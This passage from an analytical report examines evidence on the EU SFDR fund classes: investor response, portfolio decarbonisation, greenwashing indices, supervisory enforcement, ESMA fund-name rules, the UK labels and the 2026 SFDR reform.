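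The timing of both studies limits their results. Advisers have had to ask clients about sustainability preferences only since August 2022, after Allcott and colleagues' main window closed and a few months before Spaans and colleagues' data end. If the classes mattered mostly as a filter for advisers, neither study was well placed to detect it. Later market totals give little sign that the top class draws money by itself. According to Morningstar's *How SFDR 2.0 Could Reshape ESG Fund Flows*, investors added €72 billion to Article 8 funds in the last quarter of 2025 and withdrew €7.2 billion from Article 9 funds, the ninth straight quarter of withdrawals. These raw totals have no comparison group, and bond funds drove the Article 8 figure, so they cannot isolate the effect of the label.

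### What buyers knew and what they could read

Allcott and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak response. One is that the classes repeated information investors could already find. Just before the regulation applied, 86% of future Article 9 funds had an explicit sustainability mandate, against 0.3% of future Article 6 funds. About 30% of the future Article 9 funds had Morningstar's top sustainability rating of five globes, compared with about 10% of future Article 6 funds. Because the declarations were broadly in line with this other evidence, they gave investors little new information.

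The other explanation is that people could not understand the classes. In July 2024 the team ran an experiment with 1,465 investors from 11 EU countries. Each participant divided €1,000 among four funds, two from Article 6 and one each from Articles 8 and 9. They did this first without sustainability information, then again with different funds and added information that varied at random between participants. Two participants, chosen at random, had one of their choices carried out with real money.

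| Information added | Change in share put into the Article 9 fund | Change in share put into Articles 8 and 9 together |
|---|---|---|
| SFDR class in the industry's usual format | +1.3 points (not significant) | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| SFDR class in a short, colour-coded format | +10.1 points | +11.4 points |
| Morningstar globes | +2.8 points | +6.6 points |

The usual format had almost no effect. The simplified version, with orange, yellow and green for Articles 6, 8 and 9, had a larger effect than the globes. This is good evidence that the investors cared about sustainability and that the standard presentation did not convey it to them clearly. It is weaker evidence about what a better label would do in the market, where nobody shows buyers a coloured table just before they decide. The colours may also have hinted at the answer the researchers expected.

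In the accompanying survey, only 23.5% of participants had heard of the SFDR, and of those, 42.3% correctly picked Article 9 as the highest class. That is about one in ten of all participants. The participants had investments, were 33 years old on average, and 78% of them had a degree, so it would be surprising if ordinary savers knew more.

Spaans and colleagues found that retail investors did respond to the class, perhaps because a bank or adviser read it on their behalf. The small effect in the study's data may instead come from something else that changed for green retail funds at about the same time.

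### Whether portfolios became cleaner

A disclosure rule can change a product even if no customer reads the disclosure, because the manager may fear that a journalist or regulator will read it. Dai, Ormazabal and colleagues (2025), in *Imposing Sustainability Disclosure on Investors*, looked for this effect in 2,487 actively managed equity funds between 2015 and 2022. For each fund, they averaged the greenhouse gas emissions of the companies it held, weighted by the size of each holding.

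The comparison group was funds outside Articles 8 and 9 whose managers had signed the Principles for Responsible Investment, a voluntary UN-backed pledge. These managers also claimed to care about sustainability but did not have to report on it fund by fund. More than 70% of the observations in this group came from funds based in the United States.

Dai and colleagues found that the direct emissions behind Article 8 and Article 9 portfolios fell by 15.4% relative to the comparison group from 2020 onward. The fall was 9.0% when they included emissions from purchased energy, suppliers and customers. The gap in direct emissions showed no clear trend before 2020, then widened each year, from about 9% in 2020 to 23% in 2022.

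Allcott and colleagues also examined the carbon intensity of fund portfolios, measured as emissions per million dollars of company revenue, using data from February 2019 to December 2021. Carbon intensity fell by about 8% in Article 8 funds relative to Article 6 funds over the regulation's adoption and start combined, but it did not change in Article 9 funds.

The two teams differ mainly in how they interpret their results. One describes a fall of 9% to 15% as a significant decarbonisation, while the other describes a fall of 8% as little effect.

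Allcott and colleagues call the fall modest because it is less than a tenth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much funds differ from one another. Dai and colleagues' 15.4% is also small by this comparison, at just under a tenth of the standard deviation in their sample. The comparison is useful for a buyer, who has to choose between funds as different as a technology fund and an energy fund. It is less useful for judging a manager, because cutting a portfolio's emissions by 8% may take real work.

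The more important dispute is whether the regulation caused the fall in emissions. Allcott and colleagues noticed that emissions in Article 8 portfolios seemed to start falling before lawmakers adopted the regulation, and industry experts told them that these funds were already cutting carbon for other reasons. If so, the parallel-trends assumption fails, and a change already under way is wrongly attributed to the regulation. Dai and colleagues' longer run of data shows no such trend in direct emissions. It shows a hint of one in total emissions, which were slightly but significantly higher for the treated funds in 2018 than in 2019, relative to the comparison group.

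### Comparison groups and managers' choice of class

The choice of comparison group explains less of the difference between the two studies than one might expect. When Dai and colleagues repeated their analysis with Article 6 funds, the comparison group that Allcott and colleagues used, the fall was 18.5% for direct emissions and 8.9% for total emissions. Four other comparison groups gave similar results.

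Managers' freedom to choose their funds' class is a bigger worry. Dai and colleagues took each fund's class from a database in February 2023, two years after the first declarations. A manager who had cut a portfolio's emissions by then might have chosen Article 8 because of the cut, so the cut would have led to the label. Dai and colleagues therefore ignored the classes and compared all EU funds whose managers had signed the pledge early with similar funds outside the EU. The fall in direct emissions was still 13.3%.

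That test removes the problem of choice, but its estimate of the SFDR's effect also includes the effect of anything else that pushed European managers toward low-carbon shares after 2019. Dai and colleagues still found a fall after excluding EU companies from the portfolios, so European companies' own reporting duties can't be the whole explanation. A shift in what European clients wanted from their managers remains a possible explanation.

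A result from Spaans and colleagues supports this. Among retail funds, those in Articles 8 and 9 cut their carbon intensity more than those in Article 6. Among institutional funds the class made no difference, but European funds as a whole cut theirs more than American ones. The label does not explain that gap, which arose either because the duty to disclose changed behaviour whatever the class or because European funds were cutting their carbon intensity anyway.

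Selling a polluting company's shares also does little to reduce its pollution. A fund that sells its shares in a cement maker lowers its own emissions figure, but the cement maker keeps operating under another owner. Dai and colleagues attributed about a third of the fall in direct emissions to companies that cut their own emissions, and most of the rest to managers' trading. When they held each fund's 2019 portfolio fixed to exclude trading, direct emissions fell by only 3.2%. They caution that managers may have picked companies already expected to improve.

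### A greenwashing index with opposite results for the two classes

Abouarab, Mishra and Wolfe (2024), in *Does the EU sustainable finance disclosure regulation mitigate greenwashing?*, tried to measure the gap between promise and conduct directly. The University of Southampton team reasoned that a fund greenwashes if it collects money from investors without making its portfolio less carbon-intensive. Their index has three steps:

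1. They add up the fund's sales of shares in a quarter, weighted by how much each holding contributed to the fund's carbon intensity, and subtract its purchases, weighted the same way.
2. They compare this figure, and the fund's inflow of money, with the fund's own averages over the past four quarters. The index rises when inflows are unusually high and falls when carbon-cutting trades are.
3. They rescale the result to run from 0 to 100, where 100 is the most greenwashing.

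The index fell by 25.6 points for Article 9 funds relative to a group of Article 6 and unclassified funds. It fell by 1.6 points for Article 8 funds, which is not significant. Article 9 managers sold carbon-heavy shares and bought low-carbon ones, while Article 8 managers did not.

Allcott and colleagues found the opposite, that Article 8 portfolios became cleaner and Article 9 portfolios stayed the same. Dai and colleagues agree with Allcott on Article 8, since their result holds when they exclude Article 9 funds. In the Bank of Italy paper *Sustainable finance regulation, funds' portfolio reallocation and real effects*, Columba, Fabiani and colleagues likewise found that funds with a "mild" sustainability commitment reduced their holdings of companies with high environmental, social or governance risk.

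| Study | Compared with | Class recorded | Main "after" period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Article 6 funds | March 2021 | November 2019 to December 2021 | Carbon intensity down about 8% for Article 8, unchanged for Article 9 |
| Dai and colleagues | Funds of managers who signed a responsible-investment pledge | February 2023 | 2020 to 2022 | Emissions down 9.0% (total) to 15.4% (direct) for both classes together |
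| Abouarab and colleagues | Article 6 and unclassified funds | End of 2022 | One year from the end of 2019 | Greenwashing index down 25.6 points for Article 9, no clear change for Article 8 |

The studies disagree about Article 9 partly because they use fund classes from different dates. Allcott and colleagues' Article 9 group includes every fund that started in that class. By the end of 2022 many managers had moved funds down to Article 8, so Abouarab and colleagues mostly studied funds whose managers felt able to stay in Article 9. One would expect those funds to have done better. Abouarab and colleagues got the same result with classes from June 2023, but the weaker candidates had left by then too.

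The index itself is the likelier cause of the conflict over Article 8. The date cannot explain it, because Dai and colleagues took their classes from the same database at almost the same time. A wind-power fund with a rush of new customers has few carbon-heavy shares to sell and must buy more of what it holds, so its score on the index rises although nobody has misled anyone. A fund's score falls when its inflows drop below their recent average, even if the manager does not change the portfolio. The comparison group is also odd for a study of EU funds, because 265 of its 370 unclassified funds are based in Australia or Switzerland.

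Timing is another reason for doubt, because the main and most quoted estimate covers the year after the regulation's adoption, which ended before any fund had declared a class. That estimate can only reflect managers preparing for the rule, or funds that were already following a different trend. The drop does persist in the study's two- and three-year windows.

### What happened when a fund changed class

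Reclassifications test the label more cleanly because a fund can change its declared class without changing anything else. If buyers pay attention to the classes, money should leave a downgraded fund.

Scherer and Hasaj studied funds that moved from Article 9 to Article 8 in 2022. When they analysed each management company separately, most had lower flows after the change, but none of the estimates was statistically significant. When they pooled the companies, flows were about 10% lower in the first month, with no significant effect after that. They conclude that the Article 9 label attracts money.

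Allcott and colleagues followed funds for nine months after a change of class and found that neither upgrades nor downgrades affected flows. Timing alone can't easily explain the difference from the EDHEC result. If the EDHEC figure means a tenth of a fund's assets, a loss of that size spread over all nine months would still lower the average monthly flow by about one percentage point, well outside Allcott and colleagues' margin of error. However, their downgrades include funds that moved from Article 8 to Article 6, where a reaction seems less likely, and this could dilute any effect among funds downgraded from Article 9.

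The EDHEC result also assumes that the downgrades surprised investors. But some managers had discussed their plans openly in the autumn of 2022, and the Commission's strict reading of Article 9 had been public for over a year. A single month's effect from a limited set of companies is weak evidence that buyers track the classes, though it could have come from a few large clients whose own rules required an Article 9 fund.

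Reclassification barely changed most funds' portfolios either. The carbon intensity of downgraded funds rose by about 6%, starting a few months before the downgrade. Allcott and colleagues describe this rise as insignificant in their text, but their regression table marks it as significant at the 5% level. The carbon intensity of upgraded funds did not fall significantly, though a separate carbon risk score fell by about 2%.

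Allcott and colleagues suggest that this may be why so many managers gave up Article 9, which brought legal risk and no visible reward. If so, managers had earlier rushed into the higher classes for a reward that mostly didn't come. Managers can over-declare because they expect buyers to care, and they may need a year or two of sales figures to learn that buyers don't.

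## How long supervision took to catch up with the fund labels

Buyers hardly reacted to the fund classes, so supervisors were mainly responsible for correcting wrong declarations. Luxembourg's regulator issued its first fine over Article 8 funds in October 2024, 43 months after the SFDR began to apply. Supervisors had started checking much sooner, but they mostly responded to what they found with letters and orders.

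| Date | Event | Months since 10 March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Denmark starts a review of eight Article 9 funds | 15 |
| October 2022 | Luxembourg starts an inspection of Aviva Investors | 19 |
| Early 2023 | Denmark orders the managers of all eight funds to correct their documents | about 23 |
| July 2023 | ESMA and the national authorities start a joint exercise | 28 |
| May 2024 | ESMA publishes guidelines on fund names | 38 |
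| October 2024 | Luxembourg fines Aviva Investors €56,500 | 43 |
| November 2024 | The name guidelines start to apply to new funds | 44 |
| May 2025 | The name guidelines start to apply to existing funds | 50 |
| June 2025 | ESMA publishes the results of the joint exercise | 52 |

### Who could object to a declaration

According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), national authorities supervise SFDR disclosures, while ESMA and its sister bodies coordinate. An authority that disagrees with a manager can write to the firm, issue a warning or order it to change its documents. It can also fine the firm, usually under the general law on investment funds. Pinsent Masons' *SFDR disclosure compliance risks ‘greenwashing’ by EU financial firms* criticises the SFDR for having no strong enforcement mechanism of its own, so a firm that breaks the rules may suffer little beyond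 damage to its reputation.

Some authorities review a fund's prospectus and sustainability annexes before investors see them. This review can catch a missing section or a name that doesn't fit the strategy. It is much less likely to show that a fund was wrongly classed as Article 8, because Article 8 sets no minimum that a fund could fail to meet.

### The first orders and the first fine

The Danish FSA was among the quickest supervisors to check the labels. Its *Thematic review of sustainability disclosures for funds having sustainable investments* began in June 2022 and covered eight Article 9 funds. This was the authority's third check on the regulation, according to DLA Piper's *Ny temaundersøgelse fra finanstilsynet om bæredygtighedsoplysninger for fonde*, so the first came less than 15 months after the regulation began to apply.

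The Danish officials read prospectuses and factsheets but did not examine whether the funds invested as promised, and they still found serious gaps. The prospectuses generally did not explain well enough how the fund would reach its sustainable objective or measure progress. Several gave too little information on how the manager decided whether an investment did significant harm. Some stated that sustainability risks might improve the fund's return, although the SFDR counts only harmful events as such risks.

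The authority called the failings a clear violation of the SFDR and the Taxonomy rules and ordered every manager to correct them, but it fined nobody. In March 2024 it published the results of an inspection of three managers' internal processes, which the 2022 review had left out. Hogan Lovells' *SFDR enforcement* summarises the results, citing the regulator's remark that managers must get better at ensuring their investments are "truly sustainable".

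Luxembourg's financial regulator, the CSSF, imposed a small fine on Aviva Investors Luxembourg over five funds that the firm had placed in Article 8. The CSSF's *Administrative sanction of 15 October 2024 for non-compliance with professional obligations* (2024) describes an inspection of the firm that ran from October 2022 to May 2023.

One of the five had promised to exclude assets that scored below a set level on environmental, social and governance criteria. Between February and July 2023 it held bonds from five countries that scored below that level, worth 5.5% of the fund on average. Prospectuses for the other four stated that they were "primarily targeting" particular UN development goals, but Aviva had no procedures that could ensure this. The CSSF fined the firm €56,500, 17 months after the inspection ended and almost three years after the first of those prospectuses.

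The law firm Proskauer's *Luxembourg CSSF Introduces First Sanction Regarding SFDR* describes this as the regulator's first SFDR sanction. The case did concern SFDR, but the CSSF's legal basis was Luxembourg's 2010 fund law, which requires sound procedures and conduct in investors' interests. The CSSF found that Aviva had broken promises in its own prospectus, not that the funds belonged in another class, so a manager with a vaguer prospectus would have had fewer promises to break.

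It is less clear whether the fine was also Europe's first. A lawyer quoted by the trade publication Investment Officer said it marked "the start of the enforcement phase", but the Danish orders came well over a year earlier and cited the SFDR directly. Hungary's central bank (MNB), which also supervises funds, was active at about the same time. The MNB (2024) ordered a fund manager to build sustainability risks into its risk policies and to have its internal auditors report on the corrections. The MNB (2025) told a manager to stop using overall ESG ratings as sustainability indicators and to make its prospectus, annual report and website consistent.

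All of this was small by the standards of financial supervision. The French regulator's summary, *Publication of the annual ESMA Report on Sanctions and Measures for 2024* (AMF, 2025), lists more than 970 sanctions and settlements under European financial rules in 2024, worth over €100 million in total. The Aviva fine was less than 0.1% of that amount.

### The joint supervisory exercise

In July 2023 ESMA launched a common supervisory action, an exercise in which national authorities put similar questions to a sample of firms. Preparation had begun in September 2022, and the authorities sent in their full results two years later. ESMA published its *2023-2024 CSA on the integration of sustainability risks and disclosures* (2025) on 30 June 2025, nearly three years after preparation began.

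Each authority picked its own managers and funds, above an agreed minimum coverage. Of the funds selected, 52.7% were Article 6, 41.7% Article 8 and 5.6% Article 9. Most authorities reviewed documents at their desks and made some visits. Most did not ask managers for figures or for extra data on individual funds. One authority had software that compared each fund's promises with its latest portfolio.

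Ten authorities found incorrect or misleading disclosures in more than 20% of the funds they sampled, while seven found none. These results are not reliable estimates of national greenwashing rates. Authorities used their knowledge of greenwashing risks to choose funds, which should push the share up, but an authority that never asked for figures had little chance of discovering that a fund's holdings contradicted its prospectus. Of the authorities that said which class most of the problem funds belonged to, about half named Article 8.

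The individual cases show more about what a supervisor can establish. An Article 9 fund bought green and social bonds, then said it could not test them for significant harm because the issuers shared too little information. ESMA treated this as a breach because an untested investment cannot meet the definition of a sustainable investment. One fund listed every UN development goal among its aims and later reported contributing to one or two of them. Even some Article 6 funds had pictures of windmills and wildlife on their websites, which their managers removed after the authorities asked about them.

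ESMA also objected to claims that were too low. One fund had promised at least 20% sustainable investments and held 98.5%, and another had promised 5% and held 81.9%. ESMA thought such promises misled investors and could look deliberately unrealistic. So managers who under-declared as a precaution could not count on a supervisor's approval either.

Most authorities judged compliance satisfactory overall, although ESMA saw significant room for improvement, especially on the SFDR. By December 2024 one authority had used formal enforcement and another was considering it. The rest thought letters, orders and warnings would fix the problems better, and most reported that managers had already corrected every misleading disclosure the authorities had found. This is a reasonable way to get documents corrected, but it does little to deter other managers, because a firm that over-declares can expect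 to keep whatever it earns before it is asked to stop. ESMA accepted the authorities' preference but reminded them to use their full powers.

### The DWS cases

DWS, the fund management arm of Deutsche Bank, received the largest penalties in European fund greenwashing, but they were not imposed under the SFDR. According to ESG Today's *SEC Fines Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS $19 Million Following Greenwashing Investigation*, the American case followed allegations by Desiree Fixler, the firm's former head of sustainability. She reportedly alleged that its annual report misrepresented how much money DWS invested with environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors in mind. DWS had dismissed her in March 2021, the month the SFDR began to apply.

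The US Securities and Exchange Commission settled with DWS's American subsidiary in September 2023. The $25 million in the SEC's *Deutsche Bank Subsidiary DWS to Pay $25 Million for Anti-Money Laundering Violations* (2023) covers two cases, with $19 million for the ESG case and $6 million for one about money-laundering controls. A database of SEC cases at NYU Law shows that the ESG charges were brought under the Advisers Act, the general American law on investment advisers, and included a failure to adopt and implement adequate policies. According to *SEC Continues to Focus on ESG*, by the law firm Stradley Ronon, DWS pointed out that the SEC had not alleged material misstatements in its funds' prospectuses. The law firm also says the penalty was well above the earlier ones of $1.5 million for BNY and $4 million for Goldman Sachs.

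The Frankfurt public prosecutor fined DWS €25 million in April 2025 over advertising that included the claim that the firm was a "leader" in ESG. This case, too, concerned the company's claims about itself rather than how any fund was classified.

The American ESG penalty was roughly 300 times the Aviva fine, and it came more than a year earlier. General rules against misleading investors have an advantage here because the regulator needs only a claim and evidence that the firm did something else, not a legal definition of sustainability. That evidence can be hard to get without an insider. The rules also don't address funds that claim little and deliver it, as many Article 8 funds do.

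### Criteria for fund names

ESMA cannot amend the SFDR, but it can issue guidelines that national authorities and firms must make every effort to follow. In May 2024 it used that power to specify when a fund's name is misleading. Some national authorities had acted earlier. In June 2022 the MNB (2022) advised against using the word "sustainable" in the names of Article 8 funds, and in March 2023 the CSSF issued guidance on names.

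It made sense for ESMA to set criteria for fund names, because names seem to have attracted investors' money, while the article numbers had attracted little or none. According to research cited in ESMA's (2025) study of the guidelines, the share of standard European retail funds with ESG-related words in their names rose from 5% in 2019 to 15% by mid-2024, and funds that added such words took in extra money over the following quarters.

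| Words in the name | Share of investments that must serve the fund's stated aims | Companies the fund must exclude | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transition, social or governance terms | 80% | Controversial weapons, tobacco, breaches of UN or OECD conduct standards | "Transition" needs a clear and measurable path |
| Environmental or impact terms, including "ESG" | 80% | The same, plus many fossil fuel companies | "Impact" must be positive and measurable |
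| Sustainability terms | 80% | The same as for environmental terms | At least 50% in sustainable investments |

The fossil fuel exclusions come from the rules for Paris-aligned benchmarks. They bar companies that earn at least 1% of their revenue from coal, 10% from oil, or 50% from either gas or carbon-intensive electricity.

The exclusions constrain managers most, because the other two thresholds still depend on the manager's own choices. The 80% threshold applies to investments that serve characteristics the manager has chosen, and the 50% threshold applies to "sustainable investments", which each manager still defines. Morningstar reports that Sweden and Denmark ask for 80% and 85% instead of 50%. The exclusions are based on a company's revenue, which an outsider can look up, though the lists of excluded companies differ somewhat because managers compile their own or buy them from data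 firms.

### How funds responded to the guidelines

Around 4,900 EU funds had ESG-related names in May 2024. ESMA collected the notices that the 25 largest managers sent to investors about its fund-name guidelines before the deadline of 21 May 2025. These covered 924 funds with €840 billion in assets. Managers renamed 600 of the funds and changed the investment policy of 530, mostly by adding exclusions. Roughly 400 funds changed only their name, 330 only their policy and 200 both.

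The notices cannot show how many funds changed nothing, since their managers had no reason to write to investors. ESMA cites a wider estimate from Morningstar that managers had renamed about 1,450 funds since January 2024, or 30% of those in scope. Some of the other 70% tightened their policies, and others may have met the criteria already.

Of the 600 renamed funds, 61% dropped ESG terms altogether and 21% moved to a term with looser conditions, for example from "Sustainable" to "ESG". Almost half of those that dropped the terms replaced them with a word such as "Screened", "Select" or "Committed". The German campaign group Finanzwende accused 674 funds of using new names to get around the climate rules. ESMA is less harsh but concedes that the new words could be a problem if managers mean them to signal the same thing as the old ones.

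ESMA then examined the portfolios of 4,017 funds for holdings in companies that the fossil fuel rules exclude. Funds with such holdings were about 60% more likely to change their names than funds without any. Renaming alone cut the value of these holdings in funds with environmental or sustainability names from €17.4 billion to €5.9 billion. This made the names more accurate, which was the purpose of the guidelines, without requiring managers to sell any shares.

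Some managers did sell these fossil fuel holdings. Funds that kept their ESG terms reduced them by more than 40% after April 2024, while funds that dropped the terms reduced them only slightly. ESMA does not attribute the whole difference to the guidelines. Investors were withdrawing money from the funds that kept their terms, which shrinks every holding, and the decline seems to have begun before ESMA published the final text.

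Supervisors also followed up on fund names faster than they had on the classes. In March 2026, less than ten months after the deadline for existing funds, the Dutch regulator demanded that managers disclose every exclusion in full and monitor compliance continuously, according to RegAlert's *Align Sustainable Fund Names with Requirements* (2026).

### Late supervision or an undefined term

The classes may have filled up with weak funds because nobody was checking, or because there was nothing definite to check. Supervisors have an interest in the second explanation. In the joint exercise, they told ESMA that the SFDR lets the firms they supervise define key concepts, such as "sustainable investment". ESMA agreed that categories with clear criteria would ease the problem.

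This excuse only partly holds for Article 9. The Commission had set out what such a fund could hold in July 2021. A supervisor could have asked each manager for its percentage of sustainable investments without settling how to calculate it, and a manager who answered 40% would have been in breach by its own count. In practice, most managers were asked through the templates of January 2023. The mass downgrades had come by then, ahead of the Danish orders and 21 months before the Luxembourg fine. Asking for a number was enough to make managers downgrade without anyone being punished, and a supervisor could have done that in 2021, though it would not have caught managers who counted generously enough to reach 100%.

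Most of the inflation, however, happened in Article 8. If a supervisor had inspected every fund on the day it moved up from Article 6, it would probably have found most of them correctly declared. Earlier inspections would have caught more broken promises like Aviva's, but a fund that promised almost nothing could pass every inspection.

Several authorities supplied their own definition of the undefined term, which they could then enforce. Sweden and Denmark set percentages, and Hungary set rules for names. As a result, funds sold across the EU face different standards in different countries, which a single regulation was supposed to prevent.

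The name guidelines come closest to testing whether labels were inflated because Article 8 set no minimum or because supervision was slow. They attached conditions to a word in a fund's name, while the managers and supervisors stayed the same. Managers renamed hundreds of funds before the conditions applied to them, when no supervisor could yet have punished a breach. But American managers, who faced political hostility to ESG at home, were especially likely to rename funds with fossil fuel holdings, so some of the new names may have had as much to do with American politics as with ESMA's guidelines. Still, the missing minimum probably explains more of the inflation than slow supervision does, though supervisors could have moved many funds out of Article 9 a year earlier by asking questions sooner.

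## Fund labels that set criteria first

If the lack of minimum criteria did more damage than slow supervision, legislators can fix the problem by setting those criteria before anyone uses the label. The United Kingdom did this with fund labels that managers have been able to use since July 2024. On 19 November 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on a rewrite of the EU's SFDR that would do something similar. In both systems, the manager still decides whether its own fund qualifies.

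### The four UK labels

The UK never adopted the SFDR. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British fund managers, published its own rules in November 2023, by which time it could see how Articles 8 and 9 had turned out. It created four labels:

- **Sustainability Focus** is for funds that invest in assets that are already environmentally or socially sustainable.
- **Sustainability Improvers** is for funds whose assets have the potential to become sustainable over time.
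- **Sustainability Impact** is for funds that aim to bring about a specific, measurable benefit and can explain how their investments will cause it.
- **Sustainability Mixed Goals** is for funds that combine two or more of these approaches.

The FCA does not rank the labels, so a manager has no "dark green" class to climb into.

A labelled fund must state a sustainability objective and invest at least 70% of its assets, by value, in line with it. The manager chooses the standard for what counts, but the standard must be based on evidence and measure sustainability in absolute terms, so an oil company cannot qualify merely by polluting less than other oil companies. Someone independent of the investment team, inside or outside the firm, must confirm that the standard is suitable. The rest of the fund can include cash and other holdings, but not assets that conflict with the objective.

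A fund without a label may not use "sustainable", "sustainability" or "impact" in its name. If it uses other green terms, it has to publish much the same information as a labelled fund and explain why it has no label. The SFDR had no such rule, so a manager could use almost any word in the name of a fund with an article number until ESMA issued its guidelines on fund names.

A separate anti-greenwashing rule has applied since 31 May 2024 to every firm the FCA authorises, including those that sell no funds. A claim about a product's sustainability must be fair, clear and not misleading, and must match what the product does. Like the American rules applied to DWS, the rule doesn't depend on a definition of sustainability.

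### Slow approvals and low take-up in the UK

The UK label is self-declared. A fund's manager decides that the fund meets the criteria and notifies the FCA, which does not approve labels. But a British authorised fund needs the FCA's consent to change its investment objective, and most existing funds had to rewrite theirs to qualify. As a result, FCA staff read many funds' sustainability claims before buyers saw the label.

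The naming rules were due to apply from 2 December 2024. In September 2024, the FCA conceded that some firms needed longer than expected, and it gave funds that applied for changes by 1 October until 2 April 2025 to comply. By spring 2025, roughly a hundred funds had a label, far fewer than the thousands that had entered Article 8 within two years.

Strict criteria probably led some managers to claim less than they could. A manager who adopts a label takes on a written objective, a 70% commitment and questions from the regulator, while one who drops the word "sustainable" from a fund's name can keep the same portfolio with much less trouble. European managers made the same calculation when they promised 20% sustainable investments in funds that could have supported far more.

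But take-up is also low because some funds couldn't qualify. At launch the labels were open only to funds based in the UK, which left out the many Irish and Luxembourg funds that British savers buy. Other funds had been sold as sustainable because they excluded tobacco or favoured companies with good ratings. These had no sustainability objective, so the system is working as intended when they go without a label. The number of labels doesn't show how many unlabelled funds failed to qualify and how many qualified but chose not to use one. Finding out would require testing unlabelled portfolios against the criteria.

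### From "quasi-labels" to a proposal

The Commission announced its review of the SFDR in December 2022, while managers were moving hundreds of funds out of Article 9. It consulted the public in autumn 2023. Most of the 324 organisations and individuals who answered the detailed questionnaire agreed that firms were using the regulation for labelling and marketing as well as disclosure, and most supported an EU system of product categories.

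In its proposal of 20 November 2025, the Commission criticises the "misuse of Articles 8 and 9 as quasi-labels". It blames the market for using the articles to present products as sustainable when the articles lacked criteria suited to that purpose. The Commission's own answers of 2021 had given the market some encouragement to do so.

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, first gave the proposal a negative opinion, then a positive one with reservations in October 2025. It asked for a full analysis of simply repealing the SFDR. It also asked for better evidence that reliable categories were feasible, because fund managers rely on companies' mandatory sustainability reports to judge their holdings, and the EU was cutting those reports back. The proposal lets managers use estimates instead, provided they follow set principles and explain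 their sources and assumptions to investors who ask.

In its negotiating text of June 2026, the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, agreed with the Commission and deleted the definition of "sustainable investment", citing wide differences in how firms applied it. The text moves simplified versions of the old conditions into the criteria for each category.

### The three categories agreed in November 2026

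The final legal text is not yet public, but the Turkish state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı, describes the deal in detail in *AB, finansal ürünlerde sürdürülebilirlik kurallarını sadeleştirecek*. The sustainable category is for products that contribute to sustainability objectives. The transition category is for products that invest in companies or projects with a credible path away from unsustainable activities. Products that take ESG criteria into account but meet neither category's conditions can go into "ESG basics".

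In all three categories, at least 70% of the investments must follow the product's stated sustainability strategy, and the product must exclude harmful industries and activities. Managers of sustainable products must report on greenhouse gas emissions and effects on biodiversity. Managers of transition products must report on emissions and fossil fuel use.

Only a product in one of the categories may make ESG claims in its name or marketing. Under the Commission's version, other products could still mention sustainability in their legal documents, but not as a central element. Gerben-Jan Gerbrandy, the Dutch liberal who led the Parliament's negotiators, added a disclaimer that, according to *Green finance reform* (2026) from his political group, Renew Europe, must appear on any product that uses sustainability disclosures without meeting the criteria. *SFDR review* (2026), from the sustainable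 investment association Eurosif, had already welcomed disclaimers in the Council's text because they help buyers tell the two kinds of product apart.

The Council and the Parliament must still formally approve the agreement. The new rules will apply two years after publication in the EU's Official Journal, so if they are published early in 2027, managers will work under the old articles until early 2029, about eight years after the SFDR first applied. Some old declarations will last even longer. Travers Smith's *SFDR 2.0*, a law firm's note on the Council's position, explains that closed-ended funds that have finished raising money before the start date would stay outside the new system. Those that promised investors Article 8 or 9 reports would probably have to keep producing them under their contracts.

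### What the 70% test leaves open

A threshold removes ambiguity only if everyone counts the same way. The hypothetical clean-energy fund discussed earlier would pass a 70% test if its manager counted whole companies (100%) and fail if the manager counted revenue shares (52.5%).

The Commission's proposal deals with this by letting the Commission specify later, in secondary legislation, when an investment contributes to an objective. Those rules could settle the question the Commission left to each manager in 2023, provided they are precise and arrive before the categories apply. If they are late, managers will again have to classify funds without them, as they did in March 2021.

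The test is also weaker for ESG basics than for the other two categories, because the strategy that a manager must apply to 70% of the portfolio can be much less ambitious. It is still stricter than Article 8, which has no minimum. However, ESG basics will take over the number 8 and the sustainable category the number 9, because the Commission wanted continuity with how the market already used those numbers. Some buyers may carry over the old meanings too.

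The threshold creates a different problem for pension and insurance products, which often hold a lot of government debt. A Council of the EU discussion paper notes that general-purpose public debt did not count towards the 70% for the sustainable and transition categories. Under that rule, a pension product with 40% in ordinary government bonds could reach at most 60%, however green the rest of its portfolio. The agreement eases this somewhat by allowing some of this debt into the transition category, under conditions.

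### Whether anyone checks a category before sale

The new EU categories are still self-declared. The Commission's article-by-article summary of its proposal includes criteria, exclusions, disclosures and limits on marketing, but no approval or outside verification of a fund's category. Neither Renew Europe nor Anadolu Ajansı reports that the negotiators added one. Choosing a category is also voluntary, as Proskauer's *SFDR 2.0 where the reform stands* points out. A manager willing to give up ESG claims in a product's name and marketing can choose no category.

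| | UK labels | EU categories, as agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | Focus, Improvers, Impact, Mixed Goals | Sustainable, transition, ESG basics |
| Minimum share that must follow the strategy | 70% | 70% |
| Who decides that a fund qualifies | The manager | The manager |
| Official check before sale | None on the label itself, but the FCA must approve changes to an authorised fund's objective | None on the category itself, but some national authorities review prospectuses |
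| Main limit on funds outside the classes | No "sustainable" or "impact" in the name | No ESG claims in the name or marketing |
| Start | July 2024 | Two years after publication |

National authorities will still supervise the funds, and should find it easier under the new rules. An official can ask which 70% of the portfolio follows the strategy and whether the fund holds any excluded company. An outsider with a list of the fund's holdings could check for excluded companies without asking the manager.

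The Commission also proposed to stop member states from adding their own requirements. That would end the differences between countries such as Sweden, Denmark and Hungary, but only the EU could then fill any gaps in the new criteria.

### How many existing funds would fail

Nobody can yet reliably estimate what share of existing funds would qualify under the agreed text, because the conditions changed during the negotiations and the detailed rules on counting do not exist yet. The Commission expected its three categories to cover "a significant share" of today's ESG products, but its summary of the preferred options gave no percentage. In December 2024, the Platform on Sustainable Finance, an expert group that advises the Commission, examined how different thresholds would affect existing Article 8 and Article 9 funds, but it was testing its own design, almost a year before the Commission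 published a proposal.

A very large number of funds will have to choose. The European Commission calculated that in June 2024 Article 8 funds made up 57.6% of EU funds and Article 9 funds 3.4%. Many of them may lose little by leaving these classes. ESMA counted about 4,900 funds with ESG-related names in May 2024, while Morningstar had counted more than 10,000 funds in Articles 8 and 9 at the start of 2023. The two counts differ in date and coverage, but they suggest that over half of the funds in the old classes have no ESG-related terms in their names. Their managers could give up the class and keep the name, though they would also have to drop any ESG claims from their marketing.

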